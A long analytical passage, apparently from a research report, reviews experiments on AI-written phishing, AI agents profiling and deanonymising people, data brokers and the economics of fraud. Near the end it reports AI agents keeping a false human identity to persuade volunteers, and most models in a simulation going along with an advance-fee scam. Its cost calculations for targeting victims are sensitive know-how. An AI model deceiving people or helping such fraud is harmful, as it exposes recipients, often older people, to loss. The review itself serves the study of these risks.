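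The control email was also a weak baseline. The researchers took spam from their own inboxes and reworked it until email programs stopped blocking it. It asked people to pay $320, while the emails to the other groups offered research work. Some of the difference between 12% and 54% therefore comes from what the emails offered, and would have appeared whoever wrote them.

The comparison with the human expert email is a better test of individual tailoring, because everyone in that group got the same text. That email did as well as the ones the agent tailored to each person. Taken at face value, this means a subject suited to the whole group was enough, and knowing more about each person added nothing.

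A mistake in the experiment makes that reading less certain. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended past the intended words to the end of the message. Eight of the 11 people who received these emails clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who got the email as planned. Heiding and colleagues suggest that the oversized link may have drawn attention. If it did, 38% is the fairer rate for the shared expert email, and the individual emails may have worked better, but 13 people are too few to show that.

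The sign-up form helped the agent a great deal by giving it each volunteer's affiliation and field, which let it find the right person even when the name was common. It produced an accurate and useful profile for 88% of people and profiled the wrong person for only 4%. A fraudster who starts with only an email address should expect worse results. The volunteers had also agreed to receive targeted emails, so a message about their own research was roughly what they expected.

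Some volunteers may never have looked at their email, which would also have lowered the rates. Forty-one of the 101 neither clicked nor claimed their gift card within a week, and Heiding and colleagues take this as a sign that the real rates could be higher. That is possible, but anyone who clicked counted as active, so leaving out the inactive volunteers removes only people who didn't click and would raise the rate in any group.

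Heiding and colleagues published the journal version in June 2026, but it reports the same click rates from the same 101 people, for emails written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. In an earlier experiment with 112 participants, some of the same researchers had found that emails written by GPT-4 drew clicks from up to 44% of recipients, and emails written by human experts from up to 79%. They extrapolated from that result and the 2024 one to forecast that AI would soon overtake the experts. AI may well have done so since, but two samples of about a hundred people are weak evidence of a trend.

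Later papers have repeated these figures without the details. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which models cyber risk, compares the 54% with a 12% "success rate for traditional attacks". *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 56 studies, presents both figures as industry findings about real phishing operations. The figures almost certainly come from Heiding and colleagues' volunteers, in which case the 12% represents three people who clicked on an advertisement for a workshop.

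### The 7,741 university staff

Czybik and colleagues presented their experiment at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. They built it into the phishing training that TU Braunschweig requires of its staff, so the recipients did not volunteer and could not opt out. The recipients were researchers, administrators, technicians and working students, and none of them supplied any information. The team began with email addresses, most of them from public web pages, and searched the web for each one. They found information about 4,010 of the 7,741 people.

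In the first group, 3,310 people got a personalised email written by AI, 100 got one written by a person, and 600 got a generic email for comparison. Everyone in the second group got a generic email, since there was nothing to personalise.

The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a single graphics processor. All were open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the parameters and anyone can run them without a provider monitoring them. Each email cost about three cents. Most of the personal emails were invitations to conferences or seminars, or requests to collaborate. One of the two generic emails was a password-reset notice for the university's file-sharing service, adapted from an earlier training exercise. The other was an invitation to a staff survey, which the researchers chose from three drafts by GPT-4o.

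Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0% for the automated personal emails, 3.7% for the generic email written by AI and 4.1% for the one written by a person. The click rate was 24.2% for the 99 handwritten personal emails that arrived. The researchers calculate that personalisation by AI increased the click rate by a factor of 2.74.

### Does personalisation almost triple the click rate?

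Czybik and colleagues write that they calculate click rates from delivered emails. They do this for the overall generic rates, but their 10.0% figure is 330 clicks divided by all 3,310 emails sent. Dividing by the 3,177 that arrived gives 10.4%, so the error slightly understates their result.

The choice of comparison group matters much more. About 85% of the generic emails that arrived went to people about whom the web search had found nothing. These people could not have received a personal email, and they may use email differently from the others. Only 83% of the messages to them arrived, compared with 91% of the generic messages to people with some public information, so more of their accounts had probably closed. Other messages may have arrived in accounts that nobody reads any more. Unread generic emails lower the generic rate, which makes personalisation look better.

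The appendix to the paper has the counts for a fairer comparison. All the percentages below are shares of delivered emails.

| Recipients | Personal, AI | Generic, AI | Generic, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some public information | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 14 of 283 (4.9%) |
| No public information | none sent | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) |
| Everyone | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 65 of 1,735 (3.7%) | 79 of 1,918 (4.1%) |

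The top row compares similar groups, because Czybik and colleagues chose at random which people with public information would get a generic email. Together, the two generic emails got 32 clicks from 547 people, or 5.9%. The click rate for the personalised emails was 1.8 times as high. The paper lists 6.0% and 4.7% for the generic emails in this row because those figures are divided by emails sent.

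With so few generic clicks, the true ratio could be from about 1.25 to 2.5, so the gain is very probably real but smaller than the headline figure. Against the generic email written by AI alone, the ratio is only 1.5, which could be due to chance. Czybik and colleagues also split this row by how much public information each person had, which the next section covers. The resulting generic groups have 83 to 98 people and three to seven clicks each, so one more click moves a group's rate by about one percentage point.

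A fraudster targeting the whole university would gain less still from personalisation, since nearly half the staff had no public information to work with. At the rates in this experiment, personal emails to the 4,010 staff with public information and generic ones to the rest would bring in about 510 clicks, a little over 50% more than the roughly 325 from sending everyone generic emails.

Even the fairer comparison is between particular emails, and a conference invitation differs from a password-reset notice in more than personal detail. Generic emails also vary a lot. In 2024 the same university sent its academic staff a password-reset notice for Outlook, and 5.3% clicked. A similar notice for Webex, sent to other employees, got 7.0%. Czybik and colleagues wonder whether staff have since become better at spotting such emails, or whether more of them were on holiday this time. They also cite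 an experiment in which AI-written emails without personal details got click rates above 30%, particularly at smaller companies. A better generic email could have closed much of the gap, and testing one or two doesn't show how well the best one would do.

### How much better could the AI emails have been?

The personal emails that a senior security researcher wrote by hand got more than twice the clicks of the automated ones. They got 24 clicks from 99 people, so the true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 34%, but even the bottom of that range is well above 10%. The researcher had seven minutes per person and exactly the same information as the models, so the models' weakness was in how they used that information.

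This seems to contradict the tie between AI and human experts among the 101 volunteers, but the two studies differed in both the human task and the AI systems. Heiding and colleagues' experts wrote one email for a whole group, while the researcher in the later experiment wrote to each person separately. Heiding and colleagues also used two of the strongest commercial models of 2024. Czybik and colleagues chose much smaller models that they could run themselves, partly because the university's privacy rules barred sharing staff data with outside providers.

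Czybik and colleagues treat their own result as a lower bound on what better models could achieve, and the handwritten emails as an upper bound. The lower bound is more convincing. In a small trial with consenting participants, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models, though the researchers didn't send any emails based on them. The upper bound is less convincing because a model could write better emails than one person does in seven minutes. All the experiments described here, including those on older people and on judged believability, used models from 2025 or earlier, so today's models could probably beat the 10%, though we can only guess by how much.

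### What raised or lowered the rates at the university

A week before the first phishing email, the university warned all staff about the exercise and sent them links to training material. It told them to delete suspicious emails and not click on links, even if they thought a message was part of the exercise. The university also trains staff regularly. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people without such a warning clicked more, and conclude that their own click rates are probably too low.

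The warning could have the opposite effect on the comparison between personal and generic emails. The password-reset notice was closely modelled on emails from past exercises, so staff who had just reread the training material would have recognised it more easily than an invitation to a conference in their own field. If the warning protected people better against the generic emails, it made personalisation look more effective than it would be among people with no training.

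The university exempted the researchers' server from its spam filter, so every email sent to a working account reached the inbox. This clearly raised the rates, though it may not have mattered much at this scale, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when Czybik and colleagues tested it on the attacks. They admit that a filter could have caught the campaign by the sender names the emails shared. A fraudster who sends a million messages gives filters many more such patterns to detect.

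A click also doesn't always mean that the email fooled somebody. The researchers invited everyone who clicked to fill in a short questionnaire, but only 19 people finished it. When asked whether they had suspected something was wrong, those who had clicked on a personal AI email gave an average answer of 3.6, where 5 meant strong agreement. Curiosity was a common motive for clicking. Respondents had already seen a web page telling them that the email was an exercise, so hindsight may have affected their answers. Still, some may have clicked to see what the suspicious email was, which earns a fraudster nothing.

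### Older volunteers

Neither of these experiments involved the people who lose most to the frauds in the Epsilon and KBM cases. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers. They recruited the volunteers through a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. The volunteers were unpaid and had agreed to take part in a study about emails.

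Each volunteer received between one and three emails, 268 in total. Twelve people clicked, which is 11% of the volunteers but only 4.5% of the emails. The second figure is the one to compare with the university experiments, where each person got one email. The security firm Proofpoint found that 5.8% of the test phishing emails its clients sent to their own employees in 2024 succeeded, according to a Reuters report republished by Carrier Management (2025). That comparison is rough because office workers and retired people are different audiences.

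Apart from the recipient's name, each email had the same text for every volunteer who got it. The emails offered things like a discount programme for older people or news of a charity. Reporters had produced several dozen with five chatbots and kept the nine that seemed most likely to deceive, which probably raised the click rate. But Heiding and Lermen think people are more careful than usual when they know they are in a study on emails and get several odd ones within a few days.

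The experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the AI-written emails were more effective than human-written ones would have been. It also can't rank the chatbots. Emails from Meta's chatbot got eight of the 12 clicks and those from DeepSeek and ChatGPT got none, but Reuters cautions that the test was not meant to compare them. With nine emails in all, one appealing subject could decide the order.

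Heiding and Lermen write that the 12 people were "compromised", which is too strong, because their clicks led straight to a page explaining the study. Nobody asked them for a password or a payment, and some might have stopped if asked. The experiment still shows that cheap AI emails written without research on the recipient get a few clicks per hundred from older people, about what generic phishing gets elsewhere.

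### How believable people say the messages are

Two studies from 2026 asked people to judge personalised messages instead of sending the messages to their inboxes. This let the researchers use more intrusive details than an ethics committee would allow in messages sent to someone's workplace, but they recorded people's opinions rather than whether people clicked.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, recruited 180 American workers online and asked each for details about their job, including the first name of a coworker and a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote phishing emails to each person, usually eight, using four amounts of detail. The participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

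| Details available to the model | Average score (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the most detailed emails clearly led more people to say they would click than the least detailed ones did. The increase was about a third, smaller than the 1.8-fold increase at the German university, though even the least detailed email here named the person's employer. The percentages don't show how often people would click in practice. Almost a third of people who had been told they were looking at phishing said they would open a link in an email whose only personal detail was their employer. That is about eight times the rate at which staff in Braunschweig actually clicked on generic emails.

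The written comments show why personal detail sometimes fails. Participants mentioned the fit between an email and their work 329 times, and a third of those mentions were negative. One person rejected an email about lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans". Others noticed that a colleague would have sent such a request through Microsoft Teams or phoned. These mistakes revealed that the emails were fake. Participants supplied the personal details in this study, so the model probably invented most of the mistakes. An agent that gathers facts from the web will also introduce errors, such as mixing up two people with similar names, which Czybik and colleagues saw in some of their profiles.

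Among people in Francia and colleagues' survey who chose not to click, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28% as the emails became more detailed, and the share who would simply delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave this way at work, personalised campaigns have an advantage that click rates don't measure, because deleting an email doesn't warn anyone else. People in the survey had to choose a single action and couldn't choose to ignore the email, so the effect needs testing in real inboxes.

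*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* used five language models to write almost 18,000 emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people. The researchers sent none of them. They showed 35 to volunteers who had no connection with the people addressed, and showed 35 real phishing emails from an industry database to a second group. Each group had 35 raters, and everyone also saw two ordinary office emails. On a scale from 1 to 5 for suspiciousness, the AI emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing averaged 4.44. The raters who saw the AI emails found them slightly less suspicious than the genuine office emails, which they gave an average of 3.11.

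The gap is large, but the comparison favours the AI emails. The real phishing emails came from a database of reported emails, so the most convincing ones are probably missing. The office emails came from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and may have seemed strange for that reason alone.

The raters also couldn't check personal details, which matters more. A typical AI email contained between 17 and 50 names of people, places, organisations and the like, but only one or two came from the target's own posts. The models made up most of the rest. An invented friend or club makes an email look personal to a stranger, but the target would know it was invented, and the comments Francia and colleagues collected suggest that many would stop reading there. The low suspicion scores therefore show that the emails are fluent and plausible, but they are probably a poor guide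 to how many of the 200 people would have clicked.

### Clicks and money

All the experiments that measured behaviour end when the recipient clicks. The recipient then sees a page explaining the exercise or a short survey, so the experiments don't measure whether that person would have typed in a password or sent money. Heiding and colleagues want to measure this in future. For now, the conversion rate still comes from ordinary marketing.

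None of these studies recorded a financial loss. The closest evidence is an interview with Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician who clicked on the email about a discount programme and couldn't explain why, since he didn't need a discount. He told Reuters that he had nearly lost $200 the previous Christmas, when he gave his card details in reply to a real scam email about a delivery fee, but his bank blocked the charge.

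Getting 1.8 times as many clicks may not produce 1.8 times as many victims. Herley's explanation of the Nigerian emails implies that a more plausible message also attracts people who will back out later, so the conversion rate may fall as the click rate rises. The conversion rate could also rise, if people who believe a message comes from a real colleague are readier to do what it asks. To settle this, an experiment would have to let people go further than a click, for instance to a login page that records whether they start typing but does not save what they type. None of these studies did that. They also tested only email, not the phone calls and text messages that many frauds against older people rely on.

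## Does brokered data add to what an agent can find by itself?

In the experiments with AI-written emails, the agents worked from public web pages, social media posts or details that participants supplied, not from files bought from a broker. Nobody has measured what brokered data adds for a fraudster who has an agent, so any answer has to rely on indirect evidence.

Agents can both lower and raise the value of brokered data. If an agent can build a file on a person for a few cents, it is a substitute for the broker, and a fraudster has less reason to buy a file. But an agent can also turn a brokered record with little more than a name, an address and an age into an approach tailored to that person. The agent and the record are then complements, and cheaper agents make the record worth more. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the data is used to make a story believable, reach people,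 choose victims or pass identity checks.

### Making a story believable

Agents replace brokers most easily here, because marketing lists never contained much that would make a message convincing. Heiding and colleagues' agent already profiled 88% of their volunteers well. When it fell short, it had usually identified the right person but found too little about them.

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent could find out about 30 consenting people, given only their full names and main affiliations. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person, and the researchers checked each one by hand and found 93% correct. Human experts found about 15 facts per person in 18 minutes, all correct. At the average American wage, that is about 68 cents a fact. The agent cost under $3 per person, or about three cents a fact.

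Chen and colleagues chose the 30 people, all first authors at a computer science conference, because so much about them is public. An agent would probably find far less about a retired bus driver. Accuracy also depended on the model. In one category of sensitive facts, the GPT-4o version was right every time and the GPT-4.1 version only about a fifth of the time.

Models can also infer things that people never state. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which language models inferred writers' locations, occupations and incomes from their text. Chen and colleagues repeat an example in which a blogger complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", which points to Melbourne, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school, which points to an age of about 45 to 50. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) cites similar work on photos. Incomes inferred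 this way are guesses, as are many of the incomes in brokers' files. The bigger limitation is that inference works only on people who post a lot in public.

A three-dollar profile is too expensive for a mass email. At the 10% click rate from the German university and the middle conversion rate of 2.35%, the average payout per victim would have to be almost $1,300 to cover the cost of the profiles. The three-cent profiles that Czybik and colleagues made are closer to affordable for a mass campaign, but the web search found nothing to put in a profile for nearly half the staff.

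A broker's record could help an agent with those people. An age and home town from a marketing list could help it identify the right person among several with the same name, as the sign-up form did in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues. Brokered data could plausibly complement an agent's own searches in this way, but no experiment has tested this.

### More information, fewer clicks

If more personal detail made a message more persuasive, a fraudster would have a reason to add a broker's file to what the agent found. The university experiment is the best test of this. Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public information into three groups by the length of the profile the model wrote about them, and the group with the longest profiles clicked least.

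| | Shortest profiles | Middle | Longest profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the personal AI email | 12.7% | 12.1% | 6.3% |
| Clicked on a generic email | 5.5% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Similarity between source text and profile (0–1) | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of the profile's words that reappeared in the email | 18% | 18% | 17% |
| Emails with little or no vocabulary in common with the profile | 65% | 62% | 70% |

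The second row combines the two generic emails, with counts calculated from the published percentages. The last three rows are the researchers' measures of how much of a person's information remained after each step. The similarity figures are each group's 60th percentile, and the shares of reused words are medians.

Czybik and colleagues attribute the drop to how the model used the extra material. When it had only a few facts, it repeated them in a short, specific email, but when it had many, it paraphrased and drifted towards general themes, which made the email vaguer. The first measure fits this explanation well, although some decline would happen anyway because a summary of a longer source must leave out more words. The other two measures differ so little between groups that they can hardly explain why the click rate halved.

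The rival explanation is that people with a large public presence are warier. If so, they should also have clicked less on the generic emails, which had the same text for everybody, but they clicked about as often as everyone else. That counts against the rival explanation but doesn't rule it out. Each group had about 180 people and 10 to 12 clicks, so even if people with long profiles were half as likely to click on generic emails, the experiment could easily have missed the difference.

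Prominent researchers may also delete conference invitations out of habit, because they probably get a lot of unsolicited ones. Many of the personal emails resembled such invitations. A password-reset notice looks no more familiar to them than to anybody else, so their responses to the generic emails couldn't reveal that habit.

Personalisation roughly doubled the click rate for people with short and medium-length profiles and made almost no difference for those with long ones. That suggests a few facts are enough, at least for small models like these. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* also supports this. In the Instagram posts used to write its emails, the information gained from each extra post fell sharply after the first three, levelled off after the fifth and was close to zero by the tenth.

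This does not mean that the few details in a marketing list entry are enough. Even a "short" profile in the university experiment could run to about 350 words (476 tokens). The kind of detail also matters. The details that helped in the survey by Francia and colleagues were a coworker and a shared project, and marketing lists rarely contain anything comparable. The closest equivalent from a broker is the list of relatives in a people-search report.

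### Linking pseudonymous posts to a name

People write about illness, debt and loneliness under pseudonyms, and a fraudster who identified them could use those details in a scam story. A marketing list records only whether a person has such a problem. Several teams have tested whether agents can identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers and asked an agent to identify each person. It identified 226 correctly (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues point out that these users were much easier to identify than most people with pseudonymous accounts, since people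 who link to their own CV are not trying to hide.

To avoid using private accounts, Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on people who had discussed their jobs publicly on Reddit. The best models named 47–48% of these people. In a test on 1,250 real, anonymised interviews about work that Anthropic had published, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true share may be higher, because nobody outside Anthropic knows who the interviewees were, but the gap shows that what an agent can find by itself depends heavily on how visible its subjects are.

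Wrong guesses are less of an obstacle than they seem, because a fraudster could automatically discard any guess that the model doesn't rate as high-confidence. Wen and Li found that the six strongest models with web search were right on only 18–45% of all their guesses, but on 89–97% of those the models themselves rated as high-confidence.

Cost is the bigger obstacle. At the university click rate and the middle conversion rate, a fraudster who paid $1 to $4 to identify each target would need about $425 to $1,700 from each victim to cover that cost, even if every attempt at identification succeeded. Frauds that take thousands of dollars from one person could bring in that much, but a $20 sweepstakes letter could not.

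### Reaching people

An agent's success at finding contact details depends on whether somebody has published them. In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) gave agents only the names of ten leading universities and had them find the computer science professors. The GPT-4o agent correctly named 570. It then found email addresses for 95.9% of them, offices for 91.2% and phone numbers for 71.4%. Each task cost about two cents and took about ten seconds. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 612 professors but found phone numbers for only 62.4%. Kim and colleagues asked for each detail five times and counted a success if any answer was right, so asking once would give worse results. The agents found much less about the professors' students, who publish less about themselves.

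Universities make their professors easy to contact, but most people don't have an institution that does this for them. Harrison Dupré's December 2025 article *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* describes a test of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok returned a current home address for ten of them, an outdated one for seven and a work address for four. In a dozen cases it returned details of somebody else, often in a list of people with similar names. It frequently added phone numbers, email addresses and information about relatives that Harrison Dupré had not asked for.

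*Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) notes that the screenshots credited a data broker with at least some of those addresses. The public web that an agent searches includes pages that people-search sites post to attract customers. An agent that reads such a page saves the fraudster the price of a report, which Sherman puts at a few dollars or even cents, but it still depends on the broker having collected the data. The same applies to the relatives' names needed by a scammer posing as a grandchild.

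Brokers can also return few matches and wrong addresses. In *Cybercasing 2.0* (Choi, Akkus and colleagues, 2018), researchers in Berkeley sent a broker 2,824 usernames from public video accounts and asked for the matching postal addresses, which the industry calls an append request. The request cost $500 to set up plus ten cents per match. The broker matched nine usernames, so each match cost about $56. The researchers also looked up themselves and their families. The addresses were right for one author's father and one cousin, but in the wrong state for the author and another cousin.

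Choi and colleagues suggest that many people never shop with the email address on their video account, which leaves brokers nothing to match. They also point to the type of broker. A credit bureau needs a file on nearly everyone because its clients choose the names, whereas a list broker chooses which names to send and can leave out people it knows little about. Choi and colleagues picked this broker mainly for its low set-up cost, so a better one might have matched many more people. Still, a marketing broker may be a poor place to look up someone the fraudster already has in mind.

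### Choosing victims

Choi and colleagues' second purchase went better. They bought a list of 5,000 women about to marry for 20 cents a name, the same price the Duke researchers paid for many of their records in 2023. The list included names, postal and email addresses, and wedding dates. Public information could confirm that some of these women were engaged, but finding 5,000 such women by searching the web would have taken much more work.

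An agent normally starts with a name, as the buyer of a people-search report does. It can also compile a list of people who share a trait if somebody publishes that information, as the agents did with computer science professors. No institution publishes the names of people who have Alzheimer's disease or who send money to psychics. Age and income are only slightly easier to find. They appear on the web for some people, usually well-known ones, and a model can sometimes guess them, but a broker can supply at least an estimate for thousands of households at once.

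A person's history of answering solicitations is the hardest of these traits to replace, because only the companies that received the replies have it. It also mattered most in the mail-fraud cases, where Macromark admitted that the most effective lists were of earlier victims. Agents don't make that record public, but they let a fraudster build a similar one for less money, since every campaign shows who replied. A fraudster who can email 100,000 people for $3,000 will soon have a list of victims without buying one.

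Cheap messages also make choosing less important, as Herley's argument about scammers' labour implies, and the worked example below puts numbers on that.

### Passing identity checks

Social Security numbers don't appear on staff pages or in holiday photos, so an agent that searches the ordinary web can't replace an identity file. Choi and colleagues cite a 2013 report of a criminal service that charged $1.50 for the Social Security number and date of birth of a person whose name and address the buyer already had, and $15 for a full credit report. The prices are old, but they suggest this data was already cheap enough to use in a fraud worth a few hundred dollars.

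Agents have little effect on this use. They don't make the numbers easier to find, and a persuasive message doesn't help with a bank's form. They could matter if the fraudster has to persuade a clerk or call centre to accept the details, but that depends on how well an agent can hold a conversation. The experiments so far tested only how well agents write the opening message.

### Stale and wrong records

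Choi and colleagues estimated that the bridal list was about 50% accurate, although they report that brokers often claimed 90% or more for their lists. A quarter of the names matched a public wedding registry on full name, city, state and wedding date, and another 7.4% matched on everything except the date. For 41% of the names, no registry had anyone of that name. Some brides don't register, so the researchers also checked a sample of Facebook pages that matched names on the list. Half of the women with a registry match showed clear signs of an upcoming wedding, and so did 37% of those without one. In *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (2025), participants marked only 41.1% of the records found about them as correct.

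The harm from a wrong record depends on how the data is used. If the data only helps to choose victims, an error wastes one attempt at contact. Choi and colleagues put that loss at about a dollar for a company that sends letters and at tens or hundreds of dollars for a criminal who visits somebody in person. For an AI email, it is three cents plus the price of the name. Agents therefore make inaccurate lists more usable, and in this way they complement brokers.

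When a fraudster uses the data in a message, a wrong detail can make the fraud less likely to work than leaving the detail out. An email that congratulates an unmarried woman on her wedding makes her suspicious, and workers in the Francia survey similarly rejected emails that got their jobs wrong. Errors matter even more in an identity check, where an out-of-date address may be enough to fail.

An agent can check a broker's record against the web before using it. This works best for people with a public presence, whom the agent could have researched without the record. If the web has no information about a person, the fraudster can't check the record this way.

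### When a dearer list pays for itself

Suppose a fraudster can buy names at four cents, the price of the cheapest Datamasters list, or at 20 cents. Each AI email costs three cents to produce, leaving out the extra cent for sending. Reaching one person then costs seven cents from the cheap list and 23 cents from the dear one. For each victim to cost the same, the dearer list has to produce 23/7, or about 3.3, times as many victims per name. More generally, the ratio is

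(dear price + message cost) / (cheap price + message cost),

and it depends heavily on what the message costs.

| How the fraudster contacts each person | Cost of contact | Total per name, cheap list | Total per name, dear list | How many times better the dear list must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI email | $0.03 | $0.07 | $0.23 | 3.3 |
| Ten AI emails | $0.30 | $0.34 | $0.50 | 1.5 |
| One printed letter | about $1 | $1.04 | $1.20 | 1.15 |
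| One email researched and written by hand | about $19 | $19.04 | $19.20 | 1.01 |

A mailer who spent a dollar on each letter could justify a more expensive list if it drew 15% more victims, which helps to explain why fraudsters paid for Epsilon's models. Someone who spent half an hour on each email would hardly notice the difference in price. An agent makes messages so cheap that the name becomes the main expense. A premium list then has to be several times better than a mediocre one to be worth buying, unless the fraudster intends to use it many times.

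The test is easier to pass if the fraudster is limited by names or sending capacity rather than money, because profit per name then matters more than cost per victim. With the $136 payout from the earlier estimates, the more expensive list needs to produce 1.2 more victims per thousand names to cover the extra 16 cents per name. If the cheap list produces 2.35 per thousand, as the university click rate and the middle conversion rate imply, the more expensive one has to produce about 3.5, or 1.5 times as many. The stricter test still applies to a fraudster limited by the number of money mules, because every victim uses up some of that capacity whichever list the name came from.

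Better accuracy alone could not meet the stricter test. If half the records in the cheap list were useless, a perfect list of the same kind of people would produce only twice as many victims, not the required 3.3 times. The people on the more expensive list would also have to be more likely to pay. That may be true of past victims, but neither the court cases nor the experiments show how many victims a list of them produced per thousand names compared with an ordinary list.

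The same calculation can compare bought names with those an agent collects for free. If using a free address costs only the three cents for the email, a four-cent name has to bring in about 2.3 times as much money per email to give the same return, and a 20-cent name 7.7 times as much. A broker selling the names of university staff would find that hard to achieve. The comparison matters much less for people like the older victims of the mail frauds, many of whom have no public page where an agent could find an address.

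## Can AI agents run a fraud after the first reply?

The experiments with AI-written emails end when the recipient clicks, but some of the largest losses come after weeks of conversation. In romance-baiting, a fraudster befriends someone online, often as a possible partner, and then recommends a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) report in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* that victims frequently lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. They interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Most were low-level workers who had survived trafficking, and 30 held more senior jobs, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

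### Who does the work now

A fraud of this kind has five stages. The table combines the insiders' accounts with the broker prices given earlier.

| Stage | Who does it in romance-baiting | Known costs |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Low-level workers, who question strangers and drop the unpromising ones | One to thirty-odd cents a name, if bought from a broker |
| First contact | The same workers, sometimes with AI-written openers | $70–100 for an identity with which to set up a profile |
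| Conversation | The same workers, following scripts and using chatbots | The workers' keep and guards; no reliable figure |
| Payment | Senior specialists | A little over $200 for a copy of a trading website, according to one worker |
| Cash-out | Launderers, using mule accounts and cryptocurrency | No reliable public price |

Simpler frauds skip some of these stages. The sweepstakes mailers needed no conversation, because the letter itself asked for the cheque.

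At least 300,000 people work in scam centres across Southeast Asia, according to a UN human rights report covered in *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (Mishra, 2026). Traffickers brought victims to the centres from at least 66 countries. Workers described working up to 19 hours a day and being tortured for missing quotas, and one said he had to bring in $9,500 a day. Separate units find targets, write scripts and move the money.

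Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that survivors sketched and staffing data that personnel staff confirmed. About 260 people, or 87% of the staff, handled first contact and conversation. The other 40 or so ran the payment stage, the laundering, the technology and the business as a whole. These figures come from a single division, so they are at best a rough guide to the industry. Insiders agreed that the work is nearly all typing, much of it copying from a script.

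All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT every day to translate messages, polish them or draft replies. In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a former worker at KK Park, a compound in Myanmar, said that some approaches he improvised with ChatGPT could get past fraud victims to lose more money. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), an investigation by the research group C4ADS, examined two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines used. One translates more than 100 languages, and the other manages chats on 15 platforms, sends automatic replies and helps scammers pass victims to one another.

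AI still assists human workers in these frauds. The researcher Ling Li told Fortune (2025) that AI writes and sends the opening messages in some scam centres, but Gressel and colleagues heard of no operation that had automated the whole conversation. A minority of their interviewees described trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. People also still make the video calls, even where software changes the face on the screen. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026) describes job advertisements for people to make about 100 live video calls a day.

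### A week of texting

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could do the conversation stage alone, using volunteers mostly from a university community. Of the 32 who started the main study, 22 finished. Each volunteer spent seven days texting two partners, believing both were people. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform.

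The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (four people). Volunteers also reported more trust in the agent than in the human partners on a combined score from three questionnaires, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007).

The compliance result is less certain than the trust result. The gap is only six people, and it is statistically significant at the usual threshold only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the agent's. The agent also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle game, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted.

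The human partners were novices. Workers in compounds have months of practice and face violence if they fail, so Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better. The study also kept the conversations going by requiring volunteers to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas real targets can stop replying, and many do so early on. Agreeing to a free app is also a much smaller step than agreeing to transfer savings.

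The study does show that a model from early 2025 could keep up a false identity for a week. Some volunteers wondered whether the agent was a machine, but nearly all of them decided it was human, even after it forgot a name or introduced itself twice. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It could also mean that people had noticed the oddities but liked the partner too much to question them, which would be just as useful to a fraudster.

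Nobody seems to have used a newer model to repeat this test on people. Much of the later work uses a second model as the victim. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), for example, analyses 18,648 scam dialogues in which models played both sides.

### A small fraud with current models

Squire (2026) did the same in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, with ten current models and a much smaller fraud. A seller offers free garden furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance and never delivers. If the buyer hesitates, the seller accepts $35 now and the rest on arrival. Each model played the seller in 120 conversations and also played the buyer, in four versions ranging from trusting to wary.

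The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third turn. One seller model refused every time and another stopped to warn the buyer in almost half of its conversations, but the other eight nearly always went along with the fraud. When the seller went along, the three less wary buyers paid 87–92% of the time. The wariest buyer, which would not send money to a stranger without some way to trace them, paid only 21% of the time, nearly always to sellers that had invented an identity.

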